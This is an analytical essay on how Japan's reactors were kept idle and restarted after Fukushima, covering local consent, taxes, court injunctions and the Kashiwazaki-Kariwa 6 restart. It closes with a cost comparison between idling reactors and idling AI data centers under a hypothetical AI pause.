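In Japan only the central government regulates nuclear safety. Local governments have to protect residents but cannot legally demand anything of a plant, as the nuclear encyclopedia ATOMICA (2011) explains. They negotiated safety agreements with the utilities to gain some influence. Fukushima Prefecture and TEPCO signed the first in 1969, mainly about measuring radiation. Later agreements added inspections, prompt reports of accidents and a say over changes to the plant.

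Fukui Prefecture's standard agreement requires a utility to get the consent of the prefecture and the host town before making an important change to a reactor. Kyushu Electric's agreement for Sendai only requires the company to consult them. Reactors needed major changes to meet the 2013 rules, so these clauses gave hosts a natural point at which to object, even though neither clause is specifically about restarts.

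Niigata's agreement with TEPCO shows how weak the legal basis for local consent can be. It requires TEPCO to consult the prefecture before restarting a reactor that stopped at the prefecture's demand, but not before restarting one that stopped for a periodic inspection. In 2012, officials in Nagaoka, a city near the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, asked NISA, the prefecture and TEPCO about this. They learned that local consent rested on "social judgment" rather than on the law or the agreement, according to a Nagaoka city study.

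Scholars have long disagreed about whether safety agreements are binding. Sugawara's *原子力安全協定の現状と課題*, an article from before the accident, lists seven interpretations, ranging from a gentlemen's agreement to a contract under public law. The utilities took the agreements seriously anyway because they needed good relations with their host communities.

Sugawara's main criticism was that nobody had defined what a utility must do to earn consent. Governors set their own criteria case by case, so the outcome could depend on the timing of the next election. Saga's governor had the same difficulty in 2017, when he agreed to the restart of Genkai 3 and 4. JAIF reported that he called it "quite a difficult decision" because the status of a governor's agreement was unclear.

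A governor could keep an idle reactor off by withholding consent, but had no comparable way to stop a running one. In July 2016, voters in Kagoshima elected a governor, Satoshi Mitazono, who had promised to seek a halt at the Sendai plant, where both reactors were running. He asked Kyushu Electric to stop them immediately, and it refused. The reactors ran until their next inspections and then restarted.

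The dates in the next table come from an NRA document on relations with local governments, except those for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6. "Permission" means the NRA's approval of the basic design.

| Reactor | Months from permission to governor's consent | Months from consent to start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Ikata 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Genkai 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Ohi 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Takahama 3 | 10 | 1 |
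| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 96 | 1 |

Local consent probably didn't delay the restarts at Sendai, Ikata and Genkai, since the owners still had at least nine months of work and inspections to finish when it was given. Consent came near the end of the process only at Takahama and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and both plants faced other obstacles.

Governors used the wait to bargain with the national government. Ehime's governor, who had wanted four ministers to sign for Ikata's safety in 2012, made eight requests to METI in July 2015, including one for a statement by the prime minister. In October the prime minister said the government would take responsibility for dealing with an accident, and the governor consented to the restart 20 days later.

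### Which towns count as local

Before Fukushima, towns within about 10 kilometers of a plant had to prepare for a nuclear emergency. The government then extended the zone to 30 kilometers, which brought in many towns that had never had a say in a plant's operation. Koppenborg writes in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* that the change enlarged the "backyard" of nuclear power.

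Most of these towns were given duties but no veto over restarts. Part of the Kyoto city of Maizuru is within 5 kilometers of the Takahama plant, in the zone where people would evacuate first. But the plant is in Fukui, so Kansai Electric needs consent only from Fukui Prefecture and the town of Takahama. Under a 2015 agreement, the company must explain important changes to Kyoto Prefecture in advance and answer its comments in good faith. The Japan Times (2014) had called Takahama a test of whether the government and utilities would listen to everyone an accident could affect.

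Eight cities and towns lay within 30 kilometers of the Genkai nuclear plant. In 2017, four of their mayors opposed the restart and four accepted it, some with conditions. The restart went ahead because the host town and the prefecture had agreed.

In 2023, Kyoto Prefecture asked the national government to define by law whose consent a plant needs and by what criteria. It pointed out that every town within 30 kilometers of a plant must write an evacuation plan, but a town's rights against the utility depend on what the utility agrees to sign.

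Tokai 2 is the main exception. Its owner agreed in March 2018 to seek prior consent from five surrounding cities as well as the host village and prefecture. This was the first such agreement in Japan, according to an opinion by lawyers for the local government union Jichiroren. They wrote it partly because a company vice president had reportedly said the cities had no veto, then withdrew the remark. The reactor has not restarted, so nobody has tested what happens if one city refuses.

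Involving more local governments does not always lead to a refusal. Tottori Prefecture and five cities near Shimane 2 had accepted the reactor's restart by March 2022, although the utility formally needed consent only from Shimane Prefecture and the city of Matsue, according to the magazine 原子力文化 (2022).

### Payments to hosts of idle plants

Host communities receive grants under three laws passed in 1974. Electricity companies pay a tax of ¥375 per 1,000 kWh, which they recover from customers, and the government spends part of it on roads, schools and local businesses near power plants. The main grant had a budget of ¥74.5 billion in FY2023, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. That budget includes grants to communities that host non-nuclear plants.

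Some of the grant money depends on how much electricity a plant produces. After the accident, METI calculated this portion as if the idle reactors were still running at about 80% of capacity, and did not lower that figure until FY2016. Hosts therefore kept most of their grants during the first five years of the shutdown.

The prefectures also have their own nuclear fuel taxes. They traditionally taxed fuel when utilities loaded it into a reactor, so utilities owed no fuel tax on idle plants. In 2011 Fukui began taxing reactor capacity too, and other prefectures followed. Asahi Shimbun's *Prefectures taxing nuclear plants until the bitter end* reports that all 12 host prefectures eventually passed ordinances to tax offline reactors.

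Under Fukui's 2021 tax rates, a utility pays ¥51,200 every three months for each 1,000 kilowatts of heat a reactor can produce. A reactor that can generate 1 GW of electricity produces about 3 GW of heat, so its owner owes about ¥0.6 billion a year whether or not the reactor runs. Fukui expected ¥15.4 billion a year from all its nuclear fuel taxes, including a charge on old spent fuel that gives utilities a reason to move the fuel elsewhere.

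Revenue from Hamaoka, in Shizuoka Prefecture, shows the effect of the change:

| Five years from | State of the plant | Tax revenue (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| FY2005 | Running | 6.3 |
| FY2010 | Idle from May 2011, no capacity tax | 1.1 |
| FY2015 | Idle, with capacity tax | 5.9 |
| FY2020 | Idle, with capacity tax | 6.2 |

Shizuoka now earns almost as much from an idle plant as it did from a running one. That must have weakened the financial pressure on host governments to agree to a restart, although hotels and contractors near a plant could still lose business while it is idle.

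The government offered additional money for restarts that were hard to get approved. When Fukui's governor consented in 2021 to restart three reactors more than 40 years old, he mentioned subsidies of up to ¥2.5 billion for each plant, according to Bombo Radyo. Those subsidies are small compared with the fuel savings from running a 1 GW reactor, which can be ¥43 billion or more a year.

### Judges who stopped reactors

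Residents who believe a reactor threatens their lives can sue its owner. If they win an ordinary lawsuit, the ruling normally takes effect only after the appeals are over, but they can also seek a provisional injunction, which applies at once. When a ruling takes effect matters more than how strongly the judges word it.

| Reactors | Ruling against the owner | Overturned | Operation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
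| Ohi 3 and 4 | Fukui District Court, May 2014 | July 2018 | None |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Fukui District Court, April 2015 | December 2015 | Probably little |
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Otsu District Court, March 2016 | March 2017 | Almost 15 months |
| Ikata 3 | Hiroshima High Court, December 2017 | September 2018 | About nine months |
| Ikata 3 | Hiroshima High Court, January 2020 | March 2021 | Up to 14 months |

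The Ohi ruling was the most sweeping. The Fukui court held that people's right to life outweighed a company's freedom to sell electricity, and that the court should stop a plant if there was even a small but concrete chance of another Fukushima. It did not trust Kansai's estimate of the strongest possible earthquake, because shaking had exceeded the design estimates at Japanese plants five times in less than ten years. It also rejected the argument about the "drain of national wealth", writing that the real loss of national wealth would be losing the land on which people lived.

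But this was an ordinary lawsuit, and Kansai appealed. The appeal court overturned the ruling in July 2018, after both reactors had restarted. It found the NRA's approval reasonable and left the question of banning nuclear power to politicians.

Twenty-nine residents of Shiga, which borders Fukui but has no right to consent to restarts there, asked the Otsu court for a provisional injunction against Takahama 3 and 4. The court granted it on 9 March 2016, and Kansai shut down unit 3 the next day. It was the first time a Japanese court had stopped a running reactor. Unit 4 was already off because of the electrical fault at its restart.

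The judges found that Kansai, which had the data and the experts, had not adequately explained why the plant was safe, but they did not find that it was dangerous. They had doubts about Kansai's earthquake estimates and emergency equipment. They also thought the authorities should consider evacuation plans, which the NRA does not review, as part of the safety rules.

The Osaka High Court lifted the injunction a year later. It held that the NRA's rules reflected current science and that a utility complying with them had proved its case unless residents could show otherwise. The two courts therefore differed mostly over the burden of proof. Unit 3 restarted in June 2017. At METI's FY2015 gas prices, replacing the output of both reactors over that time cost roughly ¥90 billion.

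In 2017 the Hiroshima High Court issued an injunction against running the Ikata reactor because of Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometers away. The NRA's guide barred any site that hot ash and gas from an eruption could reach, unless the owner could show that such an eruption was sufficiently unlikely while the plant operated. The court applied the guide literally, noting that Aso had erupted on a huge scale about 90,000 years ago and that scientists could not rule out a repeat. Shikoku Electric had planned to restart the reactor in early 2018 after an inspection, but had to wait until October.

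Another panel of the same court lifted the injunction, partly because society accepted the remote risk of such an eruption in other matters. An eruption large enough to destroy Ikata would also devastate much of Kyushu. That is a good reason not to base national planning on it, though the reactor would add radioactive contamination to the disaster.

Only three of the 15 restarted reactors lost significant operating time to injunctions. The indirect effect of injunctions may have been larger, since a utility could no longer be sure that an approved reactor would keep running. According to the World Nuclear Association, the IEEJ's rule of thumb that an idle reactor costs ¥60 billion a year came from a discussion of such rulings.

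Courts have also considered questions that the NRA does not. In March 2021, the Mito District Court ruled against the Tokai 2 reactor because most of the municipalities around it had no evacuation plan. About 940,000 people live within 30 kilometers of the reactor. It was already idle at the time of the ruling, which the owner appealed.

### The phase-out and its reversal

National policy changed direction twice during the shutdown. In the summer of 2012, the government asked the public whether nuclear power should supply 0%, 15%, or 20 to 25% of Japan's electricity in 2030. Almost nine in ten of those who sent comments chose 0%, although they were not a representative sample of the public. In September, ministers adopted a strategy that aimed to end nuclear power during the 2030s.

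Business groups objected to the aim, and so did Aomori Prefecture, which had accepted spent fuel on the understanding that Japan would recycle it. On 19 September, five days after the government set the aim, the cabinet declined to adopt the strategy and agreed only to take it into account, with flexibility. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won that December's election by a landslide. Takao, in a study of Japanese nuclear policy, dates the formal break with the phase-out to 11 April 2014, when Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet adopted a new energy plan.

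That plan still committed the government to reducing dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. The commitment stayed in place for over a decade while the government pushed for restarts. In August 2022, after the fuel shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida went further and told officials to consider building new reactors and running old ones longer. The government dropped the commitment from its February 2025 energy plan.

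At public meetings in Niigata in the winter of 2024–25, residents complained that nobody had properly explained the government's decision to drop its commitment to use less nuclear power. METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy replied in *新潟県で実施した説明会（2024/12～2025/2）での主な質問と回答* that Japan still wanted to avoid relying too much on any one power source, so its basic thinking had not changed. That is hard to accept, because dropping the commitment was a change of policy, even if the target of about 20% nuclear power is below the share before the accident.

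Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, supports restarts and new reactors. On 31 July 2026, her ministers approved a policy that includes an outlook for how many replacement reactors Japan will need, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *7つの確認事項に対する政府の取組状況*.

### Why voters who opposed restarts elected governments that wanted them

The Asahi Shimbun has regularly polled voters on whether idle reactors should restart.

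| Asahi poll, early in the year | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 28 | 59 |
| 2018 | 27 | 61 |
| 2021 | 32 | 53 |
| 2022 | 38 | 47 |
| 2023 | 51 | 42 |

Public opinion on restarts barely changed for years, even after some reactors had restarted without serious accidents. Support then rose by 13 points in one year, as fuel and electricity became much more expensive. Higher electricity prices probably did more to change people's minds than the NRA's reviews did.

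The LDP nevertheless won every general election from 2012 to 2021. Few voters seem to have chosen a party mainly for its nuclear policy, and opponents of nuclear power had several parties to choose from. The Tomorrow Party, which the governor of Shiga founded weeks before the 2012 election to campaign for a phase-out, won nine of 480 seats. The LDP won 294 with about 28% of the party-list vote, because most seats go to the candidate who comes first in a district. The LDP also avoided the subject where it could, promising only to let the regulator judge each reactor.

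Elections for governor of Niigata suggest the same explanation. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant dominated the 2016 campaign. Ryuichi Yoneyama, who opposed the restart and had never held office, won by about 60,000 votes, and turnout rose from 44% to 53%, according to The Japan Times (2016). Candidates backed by the LDP won when they could make the election about other issues.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

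Niigata had delayed a TEPCO restart before Fukushima. After an earthquake damaged the plant in 2007, the prefecture and the two host municipalities demanded that no reactor restart without their consent. Unit 7 stayed off for about three months after the national regulator declared it safe, mostly because the governor had not agreed.

That governor, Hirohiko Izumida, refused after 2011 to discuss a restart until investigators had fully explained the Fukushima accident. When he gave up his bid for re-election in 2016, TEPCO's shares had their biggest one-day rise in a year, according to a Bloomberg report listed by the University of Chicago. But Yoneyama's victory soon disappointed the shareholders. He ordered three reviews, of the accident's causes, its effects on people's health and lives, and evacuation.

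The NRA gave units 6 and 7 permission in December 2017. Yoneyama resigned over a personal scandal the following spring, and Hideyo Hanazumi was elected to replace him. Although he had LDP support, Hanazumi continued the reviews and promised to seek the people's verdict before deciding. He was re-elected in 2022, easily beating an antinuclear opponent (Komiya, 2022, *Japan governor wins re-election, NHK says*).

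By then, TEPCO had lost its permission to run the plant. In September 2020 an employee had used a colleague's ID card to enter a control room, and broken intruder detectors had left parts of the site without proper protection. The NRA imposed its ban in April 2021. In a list of concerns, the city of Nagaoka told the authorities that its residents were more anxious than ever and could not possibly trust the company. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023, after judging that TEPCO could correct its own failings.

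The final stage took 22 months:

- **March 2024.** METI formally asked the governor to accept the restart.
- **February 2025.** The prefecture's technical committee reported on 22 safety topics. It found no particular problem with 18 and did not dispute the NRA's judgment on the other four, according to Niigata Prefecture.
- **April 2025.** The prefectural assembly rejected a referendum, which about 143,000 residents had petitioned for.
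- **21 November 2025.** Hanazumi announced that he would consent if the government accepted seven conditions.
- **22 December 2025.** The assembly backed him.
- **23 December 2025.** METI accepted the conditions in writing, and Hanazumi gave formal consent the same day.
- **21 January 2026.** TEPCO started up unit 6.

According to Argus' *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025), the assembly voted on the restart through a ¥31 million supplementary budget for related activities, to which members had attached a motion of confidence in the governor. Hanazumi had indicated that he would resign if they rejected it. No law required the vote, which Bloomberg's *Japan’s Largest Nuclear Power Plant Gets Formal Restart Approval* (2025) called a formal approval. Hanazumi needed it to keep his promise, and he sought it from the assembly, where his allies had a majority, rather than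 in a referendum he might have lost.

The long wait for consent also determined which reactor restarted. TEPCO had planned to restart unit 7 first and had finished the main pre-start checks by June 2024. In October 2025, while Hanazumi was still deliberating, unit 7 reached the deadline for its anti-terrorism facility and was no longer allowed to run. TEPCO had already switched to unit 6, whose deadline is September 2029. If consent had come in June 2024, unit 7 could have run for about 16 months, worth around ¥130 billion by TEPCO's estimate of ¥100 billion a year per reactor.

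### The dispute in Niigata

In the prefecture's 2025 survey, about 60% of residents thought the conditions for a restart had not yet been met, and almost 70% worried about TEPCO running the plant. Hanazumi admitted that opinion was divided but expected accurate information to persuade people, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Support was higher among residents who knew more about the safety measures, and among people in their 20s and 30s, JAIF reported. But people who already favor nuclear power may be more willing to read about it, so the survey does not show that information changes minds.

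Evacuation is the opponents' best argument. About 18,000 people live within roughly 5 kilometers of the plant and would leave before any radioactive release. Another 398,000 live within 30 kilometers and would first shelter indoors. The NRA's staff estimate that sheltering in an ordinary house would halve their dose. The whole area gets heavy snow. The Noto earthquake of January 2024, on the same coast, destroyed houses and cut off roads, so people could not have sheltered at home or driven away.

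The government promised better evacuation roads and shelters as part of the deal. Progress after 11 months was slow, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). Of 88 places where the roads need work, builders had started on seven and finished none. The prefecture aims to complete 82% by March 2030. Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but 22 of those were still being designed.

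Hanazumi could have withheld consent until the roads were finished. That would have kept the reactor off until about 2030, and the government would probably not have accepted the delay. But he gave up most of his bargaining power by consenting, and now depends on annual progress reports. His best remaining leverage is unit 7, because TEPCO will want the prefecture's goodwill when that reactor is ready, even though he has already agreed to its restart.

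Opponents also distrust TEPCO because of Fukushima and the security lapses. In September 2026, at a 20-minute meeting of the national team that supervises the company, TEPCO reported two more security problems, one involving confidential information. Opponents object to the spent fuel as well, because the plant's pools are filling up and Japan has nowhere to bury the waste.

Niigata also bears the risk even though TEPCO sells its electricity mainly to the Tokyo region and Niigata gets its power from Tohoku Electric. TEPCO has offered the prefecture about ¥100 billion over ten years, according to Nuclear News' *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2025). That is about ¥10 billion a year, or a tenth of what the company expects to gain from one reactor. The government has separately granted the prefecture about ¥12 billion this fiscal year.

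The national government made its case for restarts in a December 2025 project summary. It said that eastern Japan has a fragile power supply and higher electricity prices than the west, where most reactors have restarted, and that industry needs low-carbon electricity to grow. Business has made similar arguments throughout the shutdown. In 2017, according to JAIF, the chairman of Keidanren welcomed Fukui's consent for Ohi and wanted every reactor with local consent to restart as early as possible.

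Unit 6 will supply only about 1% of Japan's electricity, but it matters more to the east than that figure suggests, because little power can cross from the west and the reactor's output replaces imported gas. It also benefits the climate. These are good reasons to run the reactor, but they do not make evacuation any easier, and the two sides were often arguing about different things. Hanazumi reasoned that risk can never be zero and that he could not block a restart over "vague anxieties", but the unfinished evacuation road is a specific problem.

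Niigata's voters chose a governor in 2026, after the reactor was already running. Both of Hanazumi's opponents criticized how he had handled the restart, while he campaigned on the prefecture's finances, child care and a new World Heritage site. He won 554,012 votes, two-thirds of the total, on a turnout of 47%, according to Adnkronos' *Hanazumi Wins 3rd Term as Niigata Governor*. Voters did not punish him for the restart, though many who disliked it may have voted on other issues or stayed at home.

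## What idling costs: reactors compared with AI data centers

Japan spent about ¥60 billion a year on replacement fuel for each large reactor that a governor, a judge or an unfinished review kept shut down. Idling AI servers with the same electrical capacity would cost their owners roughly 30 times as much per year. No published study appears to have made this comparison. The prices are published, but the calculations that combine them and the conclusions about an AI pause are inferences.

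### One formula for both industries

An idle plant costs its owner the value of what it would have produced, minus whatever the owner saves by not running it. Idling can also add costs, such as protecting pipes from rust. The same formula works for reactors and data centers:

Yearly cost of idling = value of lost output + fixed costs that idling adds − running costs saved

Fixed costs such as depreciation and permanent staff continue whether or not the plant runs, so idling does not add them. They still determine how much cash an owner with no income has to find.

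An idled facility's owner loses revenue, but society loses what users spend on substitutes plus the value of anything they go without. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for AI and, during a one-year pause, spends $1.5 million on staff to do the same work. Society loses $1.5 million, of which the AI company bears $1 million in lost revenue and its customer bears $500,000 in extra spending. Adding the lost revenue to the $1.5 million would count it twice.

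### One gigawatt of each

Under IEEJ's rule, replacement fuel for a 1 GW reactor costs ¥60 billion a year, or about ¥53 billion after subtracting the cost of the nuclear fuel saved. Upkeep comes to about ¥27 billion. We get this by dividing METI's ¥1.2 trillion estimate, reported in The Japan Times, by the fleet's capacity just after the accident, which the World Nuclear Association puts at 44.6 GW. There is no good figure for the added cost of preserving idle equipment, so the example uses zero for both industries.

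The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a 1 GW data center using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It would hold up to 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total. The remaining $15 billion or so would mainly pay for the building, power equipment and cooling.

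Other estimates vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, gives $44 billion for 1 GW of servers. A site that draws 1 GW in total costs only about $30 billion, because cooling and other overheads leave less power for servers.

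AI developers often rent their computing. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price at $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, in an interview that the investor Tunguz quotes. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) interprets a contract for Google's chips as costing about $12 billion a year for 1.2 GW, which is a similar price.

Idling a data center cuts its running costs mainly by saving electricity. Epoch AI assumes that servers use 71% of their maximum power on average, that overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh. On those assumptions, 1 GW of servers uses 7.1 TWh a year, which costs about $0.6 billion. Wccftech puts the power bill in Foxconn's example at $1.3 billion.

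| Per year | Reactor, 1 GW | AI servers, 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lost output | ¥60 billion ($0.38 billion) in replacement fuel | $10–15 billion in rent |
| Running costs saved | About ¥7 billion ($0.04 billion) | $0.6–1.3 billion |
| Cost of idling | About ¥53 billion ($0.33 billion) | About $9–14 billion |
| Fixed costs that continue (not added) | ¥27 billion ($0.17 billion) | About $7 billion, if accelerators last five years |

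The dollar figures for the reactor use the early 2026 exchange rate. The utility bears the reactor's ¥53 billion loss until it can raise its rates, and the loss to society is roughly the same amount. The $9–14 billion figure for the data center covers only the owner's loss.

By coincidence, a 1 GW reactor running at 81% of its maximum output also generates 7.1 TWh in a year. Idling 1 GW of AI servers would therefore free about as much electricity as idling that reactor would take away.

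Society's loss from idling AI is harder to estimate. Customers who can cancel at any time presumably think a service is worth at least its price, so revenue from users gives a rough minimum for the loss. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* divides each company's revenue by its computing capacity. The result is about $21 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and almost $13 billion for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

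Both figures are probably too high because the revenue is from April 2026 and the capacity is from 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue and capacity both grew about tenfold in three years, so a mismatch of a few months matters.

Much of this computing is used for research rather than for serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Supporters of a pause want to halt much of that research, so they would count its loss as a benefit.

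### How an accelerator's life changes the result

The shorter an accelerator's life, the more its owner must earn each year to recover the purchase price. The next table spreads the $32 billion for Foxconn's racks evenly over different lifespans, and the other $15 billion over 20 years. It assumes the racks are new when the stop begins.

| Life of the racks | Yearly depreciation, 1 GW site | Racks' value left after two idle years | Racks' value left after five idle years |
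|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.5 billion | 33% | 0% |
| 5 years | $7.2 billion | 60% | 0% |
| 6 years | $6.1 billion | 67% | 17% |
| 7 years | $5.4 billion | 71% | 29% |

Epoch AI finds a similar pattern for an older generation of Nvidia servers. Its estimates include operating costs and a return on the money invested. A 1 GW data center costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

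Those costs also give a rough idea of what a company such as Meta, which uses its AI chips itself rather than renting them out, would waste in an idle year. Subtracting $0.6 billion for electricity leaves about $6–12 billion. The estimate can double depending on how long the chips are assumed to last, but even $6 billion is far above the cost of idling a reactor.

Large cloud companies now assume that servers last five or six years, up from three or four, according to Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026). In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. The investor Michael Burry thinks such estimates are too long and will lead the industry to understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, since companies can have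 good reasons to replace similar equipment at different times.

### Why reactors keep more of their value

Japan's reactors can run for 40 to 60 years. Five idle years use up an eighth of a 40-year life or a twelfth of a 60-year one, and since 2025 some owners have been able to add lost time back to a reactor's operating life. A kilowatt-hour from a reactor built in 1985 is worth as much as one from a new plant.

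Accelerators lose value mostly because better ones appear. They can physically run for seven to nine years, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), but their rental prices fall long before then. Nvidia's H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. By October 2025, it rented for $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract.

Zeoli calculates that an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023 would earn about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two. A pause during those two years would have cost the owner about $50,000. Running the chip for two extra years at the end would recover less than half of that loss if it earned $12,000 a year, as Zeoli assumes for the fourth to sixth years. A pause in the fifth and sixth years would have cost only about $24,000.

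A pause during a boom would waste the most valuable years of most accelerators, because most of them would be new. Zeoli calculates that when the installed stock grows by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are no more than two years old.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs. It can also become obsolete while switched off, if chipmakers keep improving their products. If a pause also halted the production of new chips, existing ones would become obsolete more slowly. They might gain value afterward if computing was scarce. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, when customers had rented all the capacity available on demand.

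Owners might also have to write down the value of idle machines, as Japanese utilities did when they closed reactors. Under US rules, a company records a loss if equipment's book value exceeds all the cash the company expects from using and eventually selling it, according to Rajgopal. Most new accelerators would probably avoid a write-down in a one-year pause. If nobody knew when the pause would end, owners would have trouble defending any cash forecast.

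### What an idle site still needs

The owner of an idle reactor must keep its fuel cool, but a data center has no such fuel. Its owner could switch off almost everything without endangering the neighbors, and so would save more of the running costs.

Accelerators also fail less often than some often-quoted figures suggest. At one US research center, staff physically replaced only 0.82% of H100s a year, and 0.36% of the older A100s. People have cited a failure rate of about 9% a year based on Meta's 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training a model on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli explains that an interruption rarely means a dead chip, since restarting the machine fixes most memory errors.

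These figures come from machines in use. Nobody seems to have left a gigawatt of accelerators idle for years, so their condition at restart is uncertain. Japan's experience suggests checking the cooling pipes first. Many AI servers now use liquid cooling, and water left in the pipes could corrode them, as it did in idle reactors. Wrong settings and loose connections are also likely after a long shutdown, but a mistake would usually damage only equipment.

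Because an idle data center poses no hazard, its owner, unlike a Japanese utility, could dismiss most of the staff to save money and then struggle to replace them.

Idled data centers would still need guards, because a rack worth $9 million is easier to steal than a reactor, and someone could move it to another country and use it there.

### When substitutes defeat the purpose

Japan wanted other power plants to replace its reactors, and burning more gas did not bring back the risk of a meltdown. An AI pause would fail if another country's data centers took over the work, because the dangerous systems could run there. Any substitute that limits users' losses could therefore weaken the pause, unless it avoids the kind of AI that caused the concern.

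Users can easily find substitutes when only one supplier is unavailable. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the US Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since a dispute with the company over military use. A worldwide pause would leave users with no other supplier to switch to, which would make the pause more effective and harder on users.

If one large country refused to join, the quickest way around the pause would be for foreign users to rent spare capacity in its existing data centers over the internet. Building replacements takes longer. At the sites Epoch AI tracked, construction took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW of capacity. A country outside the pause could finish few large sites in one year, but more in two, the upper end of the period Buterin proposes.

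Few countries have enough electricity to replace most of the world's AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW is about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. China and the United States could more easily supply 30 GW, but China is short of computing power for now. One large Huawei data center there has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

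If the United States or China did not join a pause, much of the paused work would therefore probably move there. A pause that left out a smaller country might work for a year or two if that country could not quickly get chips and power.

### Regulated rates and borrowed money

AI companies could not raise regulated rates as Japan's utilities did, and during a pause they would have almost nothing to sell.

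They would also enter a pause with heavy spending commitments. The four largest buyers of AI equipment forecast about $670 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from roughly $380 billion in 2025, according to Zeoli. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Much of the remaining money comes from lenders. The Bank of England estimates that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area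 is increasingly likely to spread.

If the data centers it uses were idled, Anthropic could lose revenue and still owe much of its computing bill. Kahn reports that the company has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Including chip leases, its commitments could reach $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash on hand.

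Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, its cash would last a little over three years without revenue, not counting salaries. In practice it would run out sooner. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of its power agreements last 20 years.

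A government order to stop might excuse Anthropic from some payments, depending on its contracts. The data center owners and their lenders would then bear the loss, and they would have less time to recover it than reactor owners, who have decades. Loans secured on accelerators usually run for three to five years, according to Zeoli, so a two-year pause could cover 40 to 67% of a loan's term.

The losses could also be much larger than in Japan. The nine nuclear utilities lost about $31 billion in the first two years of the shutdown. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, data center owners would lose about as much revenue by idling only 1.5 GW for two years. AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide. If the total were 30 GW, a 90% cut would cost owners about $270 billion a year in lost rent, not counting savings on electricity.

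### Who would go without

Higher electricity prices and power saving may have killed thousands of people in Japan, most of them old, by reducing their use of heating and cooling. Few people depend on AI data centers so directly. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage for work such as coding and accounting. These businesses could return to older methods during a pause, though at a cost.

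That cost would still be large. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). If customers valued the services at no more than their price, losing both companies' services for a year would cost society roughly that much, minus the running costs saved. The loss would probably be higher, because many customers would have paid more and revenue leaves out the value to people who use free versions. Thousands of companies would also be trying to hire replacement staff at the same time.

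Any deaths from idling AI data centers would most likely occur in hospitals. A hospital that uses AI to help read scans can go back to relying on doctors alone if it still employs enough of them. If it has cut staff or taken on more patients because of AI, a pause could cause longer waits and missed diagnoses. The danger would grow with hospitals' dependence on AI, as Japan's power shortage grew with dependence on reactors.

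Some of these dependencies might be hard to find in time. A government that paused AI might discover at the last minute that an ambulance service or a pharmacy chain relied on it, just as Japanese ministers discovered shortly before the 2011 blackouts that home ventilators depended on the grid. The Bank of England warns that AI is connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers, so a single shutdown could disrupt many of them at once.

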